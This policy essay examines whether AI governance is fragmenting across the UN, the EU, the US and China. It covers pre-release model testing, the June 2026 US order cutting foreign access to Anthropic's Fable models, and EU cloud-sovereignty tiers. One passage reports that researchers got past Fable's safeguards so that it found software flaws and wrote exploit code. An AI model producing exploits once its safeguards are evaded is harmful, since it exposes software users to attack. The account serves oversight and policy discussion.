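The disagreement at the UN was more open. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first session planned for Geneva in July 2026. But when the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the experts in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and most US allies voted in favor. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although it can only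 assess evidence and has no power over any company or government.

President Trump still held much the same position in November 2026. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation that might control or restrain the technology and would not let it happen, Interfax-Ukraine reported. He also said that AI had some bad elements that needed to be managed very carefully. Accordingly, the United States has kept its seat in the Network, agreed an incident channel with China and negotiated chip supplies with the Emirates. It can refuse whatever it dislikes in each of these arrangements, but it has only one of 193 votes in the General Assembly.

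In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, and Xi Jinping promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. China presented it as a way for developing countries to share in the technology. It could become a rival to the American-led institutions, but China also says it wants the UN to have the central role, and it takes part in ISO's work on AI. Whether the organisation divides states will depend on whether members have to choose between it and Western institutes, or can join for training and cheap models while still working with those institutes.

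The best evidence against a general retreat came in September 2026, when leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission published a joint call for control of frontier models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists three requests:

1. Companies should have to test models before launch and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks.
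2. Governments and regional bodies should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should build on what exists and consider a new international body to set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI passes agreed thresholds.

These governments want more international control, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign their call, so it came mostly from countries that use frontier models rather than build them. The signatories could require tests for models sold in their own markets, but they can't send inspectors to California or Hangzhou. A missing signature does not necessarily mean opposition to the idea. According to Stanciuc, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI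 agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20.

States do not seem to be splitting into camps, because the same countries do not appear together each time. At least four of the Network's ten members signed the September call (Australia, Canada, Singapore and the EU, through its Commission), and four others did not (Britain, France, Japan and the United States). The forums have multiplied, and the largest AI power avoids those that might bind it, but most other states still attend all of them.

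### Whose rules, and since when

National and regional rules are easier to find than international ones. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026. China has a registration system, and California and New York have laws on frontier developers. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary agreements.

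A developer that discovered the theft of its best model's weights would face different reporting deadlines in different places. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act allows five days for a first report of a serious cyber-security breach. California normally allows 15 days for the incidents its law covers, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The definitions also differ, so some incidents will count in one place and not in another. A company with good lawyers can meet all three deadlines by keeping to the shortest, which is inconvenient but hardly a threat to safety.

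The AI Act's timing and scope are also evidence against treating these laws as a reaction to distrust. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, long before the current quarrels with Washington, and it applies to European developers as well as foreign ones. The EU has also postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. It would have moved faster if it were using the law chiefly to keep foreign developers out.

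Regional rules can also influence what companies do outside the region. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the European code of practice, which asks them to assess and reduce the most serious risks. A company that has built such a process for Europe has little reason to drop it elsewhere. But Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The code's influence also depends on how much a company wants European customers.

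### Shared methods, national access

The evidence on testing is more mixed. The Network's members, including the United States, continue to agree on methods. But the United States has also been building a separate arrangement for models that nobody else can yet see.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers may give the federal government access to certain advanced AI models for up to 30 days before release, so that it can test them for dangers to cyber-security and national security. The order states that this is not a licence requirement. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary the arrangement is, because ten days after the order the Commerce Department used export controls against a company that had cooperated. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* also calls the review "strident, if nominally 'voluntary'".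 According to press reports cited by HSF Kramer, officials also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a smaller group of approved organisations.

That company was Anthropic. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it afterwards promised to give the US government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, send staff to work alongside government testers, donate computing power for the tests, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them. It said it hoped this would become a template for global coordination, but the promises were to the US government. UK AISI had helped test the safeguards of the model in question, and by September Anthropic had left the institute out of the tests of its next model.

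Allied governments increasingly know how to run the same test, but fewer of them can run it on the newest model before its release. Their position is worse than the Network's publications suggest, because a shared method is of little use to an institute that has to wait until then. China was never part of the shared arrangements and has tested by its own standards since 2023.

### The fear of being switched off

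Engineers distinguish between a system's confidentiality, which means outsiders can't read its data, and its availability, which means it works when its owner needs it. The Snowden disclosures were about confidentiality. A hospital still has its records if a foreign agency can read them, but it may have to send patients home if its software stops.

The remedies also differ. Encryption, privacy law and independent courts help against surveillance, but they don't keep a service running. Storing data at home, as many governments required after 2013, doesn't ensure access either if a foreign company can disable the software that reads it. Three episodes since early 2025 have made Europeans worry more about availability.

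In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. In May the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft denied that it had cut off the court but acknowledged a process that had disconnected Khan. The exact sequence of events is still disputed, but a single American order was enough to make the court doubt that it could rely on its email. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

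In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week after a public quarrel between the two presidents. It resumed when Ukraine agreed to a proposed ceasefire. In Anadolu Agency's *Avrupa istihbaratı, ABD güvencesi olmadan başının çaresine bakabilir mi?*, from November 2026, Robert Dover, a professor of intelligence and national security at the University of Hull, mentions new reports of a halt. He estimates that about 85% of the intelligence reaching the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) comes from the Americans. Europe also has no missile-warning satellites of its own. Dover says European services have responded by sharing more with each other, and governments are building European capabilities to back up the American guarantee rather than replace it.

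Dover adds that the US president is keen to show he can stop foreigners from using the newest AI models. This refers to a government order from June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected defenders. On 12 June, the company received an order to bar every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Since it could not tell which of its users were American, it shut off access for everyone.

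A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had got round Fable's safeguards and made it find several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If that is right, the order kept Germans and Canadians from an ability they could get from a Chinese competitor. This account comes from Anthropic, which was a party to the dispute, and the government has not published its evidence. But the outcome fits the account fairly well, since the government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added a filter for the method the researchers had used.

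Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce. HSF Kramer describes it as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models rather than chips. It also notes that Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the disruption, and that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' nationality. The privacy change matters because the June order also hurt American customers, who had good reason to complain to Washington. If Anthropic can identify foreign users next time, Americans will keep their access and the government will face less pressure to back down.

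European politicians reacted strongly. 24 Chasa's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, summarising a Politico article, says the US restrictions on Anthropic were the first time Washington had cut off Europeans' access to a leading American technology. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and said the episode underlined its need for technological sovereignty.

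An interruption of less than three weeks can reasonably change what a buyer does. Suppose that an independent service costs $c$ more each year than the American one, that a cut-off would cost the buyer $L$, and that the buyer puts the chance of a cut-off in any year at $p$. The independent service is worth buying if

$$pL > c.$$

If a hospital group would lose €50 million in a cut-off and the alternative costs €2 million a year more, it should switch when the yearly chance of a cut-off, $p$, is above 4%. A manager who thought the chance was 1% before June and 6% afterwards would switch, even though the models came back. Keeping an open-weight model ready for emergencies may be cheaper. If that costs €300,000 a year and would halve the loss, it is worth doing whenever $p$ is above 1.2%. Many buyers should therefore want a backup even when the risk is too low to justify switching.

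### What Europe is building

The EU has responded with a set of measures called the technological sovereignty package. Digital sovereignty usually means control over the data, cloud services, chips and models a state depends on. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that the Commission's researchers define it more cautiously, as the capacity for strategic independence "while remaining open and connected to global networks".

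Non-EU providers supply over 80% of Europe's digital products, services and infrastructure, according to a Commission figure cited in Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). The EU makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and almost none of the most advanced ones. Its proposed technological sovereignty package includes a new law to support chip manufacturing. In July 2026 the Commission also invited bids to build "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres, for which it hopes to raise €20 billion from public and private sources.

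The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is the part most relevant to a cut-off. It would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels. ITPro's *The EU is charting a course to digital independence* and Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* describe these levels, and the last column below is an inference from their descriptions.

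| Level | What the provider must show | If Washington ordered American companies to stop service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stores and processes the data in the EU | An American provider would still have to stop |
| 2 | It is independent of non-EU countries and open about where its software comes from | Depends on how strictly auditors define independence |
| 3 | EU owners control it, and its staff meet conditions such as citizenship, though the Commission may recognise some foreign providers | A European provider could continue, perhaps without American updates |
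| 4 | It fully controls its software supply chain, and no outside country can interfere | Service should continue, but new chips might not arrive |

Every public body would need at least level 1. The Commission estimates that only 1% of public services need level 4, so the strictest rule would exclude American companies from very few of them. Level 3 could affect many more contracts. Virkkunen has said that American companies will find the stricter levels difficult to reach because US law can compel them to hand over data. That concern is about surveillance, so the Act is meant to address both fears. Affected foreign companies tend to call the Act discriminatory, and it plainly favours European firms.

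The Cloud and AI Development Act is not law yet. In November 2026, two members of the European Parliament presented a draft report calling for common audits, because they fear that providers would otherwise shop around for an easy label. The Parliament expects to vote in April 2027 and must then agree on a text with the member governments, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). The target for adoption is late 2027, according to Mondaq. Matheson also reports that one of the two members, Reinier van Lanschot, defends the Act by arguing that foreigners supply the technology behind Europe's critical systems and could turn it off.

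The Commission had published the package nine days before the order against Anthropic, so the order can't have caused it. The former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had recommended such an Act in a 2024 report on European competitiveness, so the plan had commercial reasons too. The court's email and Trump's threats over Greenland probably helped. The June order made an existing project more urgent and easier to defend, much as the Snowden disclosures did for the EU's privacy law.

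European researchers disagree about whether Europe should respond by building its own models, as The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own capable models because American ones can be shut off at any time. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't match models like Mythos and should secure access by contract in exchange for investment in data centres, backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen points out that France's Mistral has fallen far behind in the past two years and that Germany lacks the power stations and data centres a competitor would need.

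Röttger is probably right about the next few years, but a contract would not have helped in June, because the order overrode Anthropic's contracts with its customers. Röttger's proposal works only if the EU is willing to carry out the trade threat. Rieck's depends on a European model good enough for essential work, such as a hospital's in an emergency, which is a much lower standard than matching Mythos.

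Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, is an encouraging precedent, but it took a long time to build. Europeans decided to build it in 2002, over American objections, partly to avoid depending on a system controlled by the American military. It began offering services in 2016. Satellites from the 2000s could still do their job fourteen years later, but an AI model that Europe starts training now will look old in two years.

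### How far each kind has gone

States have separate rules, but they planned most of them before the present distrust, and the rules overlap a good deal. States have also formed more forums, but these haven't divided them into camps. Allies are converging on testing methods, while access to new models is becoming national because of distrust and security policy. Separate infrastructure is the change most clearly driven by fear of other governments, but so far it exists largely in proposals. The separate rules are the least worrying of these developments, so describing them all as a turn to regional rules puts the emphasis in the wrong place.

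### Do separate regimes make people less safe?

The case against regional regimes runs as follows:

1. Governments will set different limits on dangerous models, and some will set none.
2. Developers can do their riskiest work where the limits are loosest.
3. The harm can still reach people in the strict countries.
4. Each regime needs its own testers, who are scarce, and its own time to finish.
5. People are therefore less safe than they would be under one shared regime.

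The first and third premises are sound, as Australia's experience with an American agent illustrates. The second is only half right, because the EU's AI Act applies to any model on the European market, wherever the developer trained it. A company that moves its work abroad is therefore still covered unless it also gives up European customers. Companies can do without those customers for a while, as Anthropic did with its first Mythos model.

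Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how governments schedule their tests. If five governments each took 30 days to test a model, the release would slip by 150 days if they tested one after another, but by 30 if they tested at the same time. The shortage of skilled testers is harder to solve, and is a good reason to share methods and logs even where each government reaches its own verdict.

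The conclusion also depends on the shared regime being strict. But a text that the United States, China and a hundred other governments could all sign today would look like the Delhi declaration. The EU's Act is better than that for people both inside and outside Europe.

The case for regional regimes has a similar structure:

1. Every tester misses some dangers.
2. Different testers miss different ones.
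3. A government that finds a danger can do something about it.
4. If one government hides a finding or gets it wrong, another can publish or correct it.
5. Several regimes therefore catch more than one would.

Nobody will dispute the first premise, and the whole argument depends on the second. Suppose that each of three testers misses 30% of dangers. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same danger only $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$ of the time. But suppose that 20% of dangers are of a kind that none of them looks for, because they all follow the same guidance. To miss 30% overall, each must then miss 12.5% of the rest, and the chance that all three miss a danger is

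$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125^3 \approx 20.2\%.$$

The two extra testers reduced failures from 30% to about 20%, and adding more would barely help. Allied institutes that converge on one method make their results easier to compare but risk losing the benefit of extra testers. They would do well to use common methods for most of a test and leave each member some time to look for whatever it likes.

More testers also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly fails 5% of harmless models, about 14% of harmless models will fail at least one of three independent tests. This matters much more if any one tester can stop a release worldwide, as Washington in effect did in June, than if each can only keep the model out of its own market.

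The United States and China can stop a company on their own territory. The EU has similar power over a company that wants to sell there. A small country without a large market mostly lacks this power, so an independent test gives it a warning but little ability to act on it.

The Fable dispute supports the fourth premise. The American government said the model was dangerous, the developer said it was not, and customers abroad had no way to tell who was right. UK AISI had already tested the safeguards and could have given an informed opinion about the Amazon report, but the decision rested on evidence that only Washington and one company had discussed. A foreign institute would also be useful when a government says nothing. CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June on White House instructions, but a foreign institute with access to the same models would not have had to stop.

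Separate verdicts seem to do little harm and some good, provided that countries still share incident reports and test results. Separate access does more harm because it removes the second opinion. The most serious gap concerns what companies do with a model before they release it, and it has little to do with the number of regimes. Closing it is mainly up to the governments of the countries where the companies work. The two that matter most, the United States and China, did not sign the September call.
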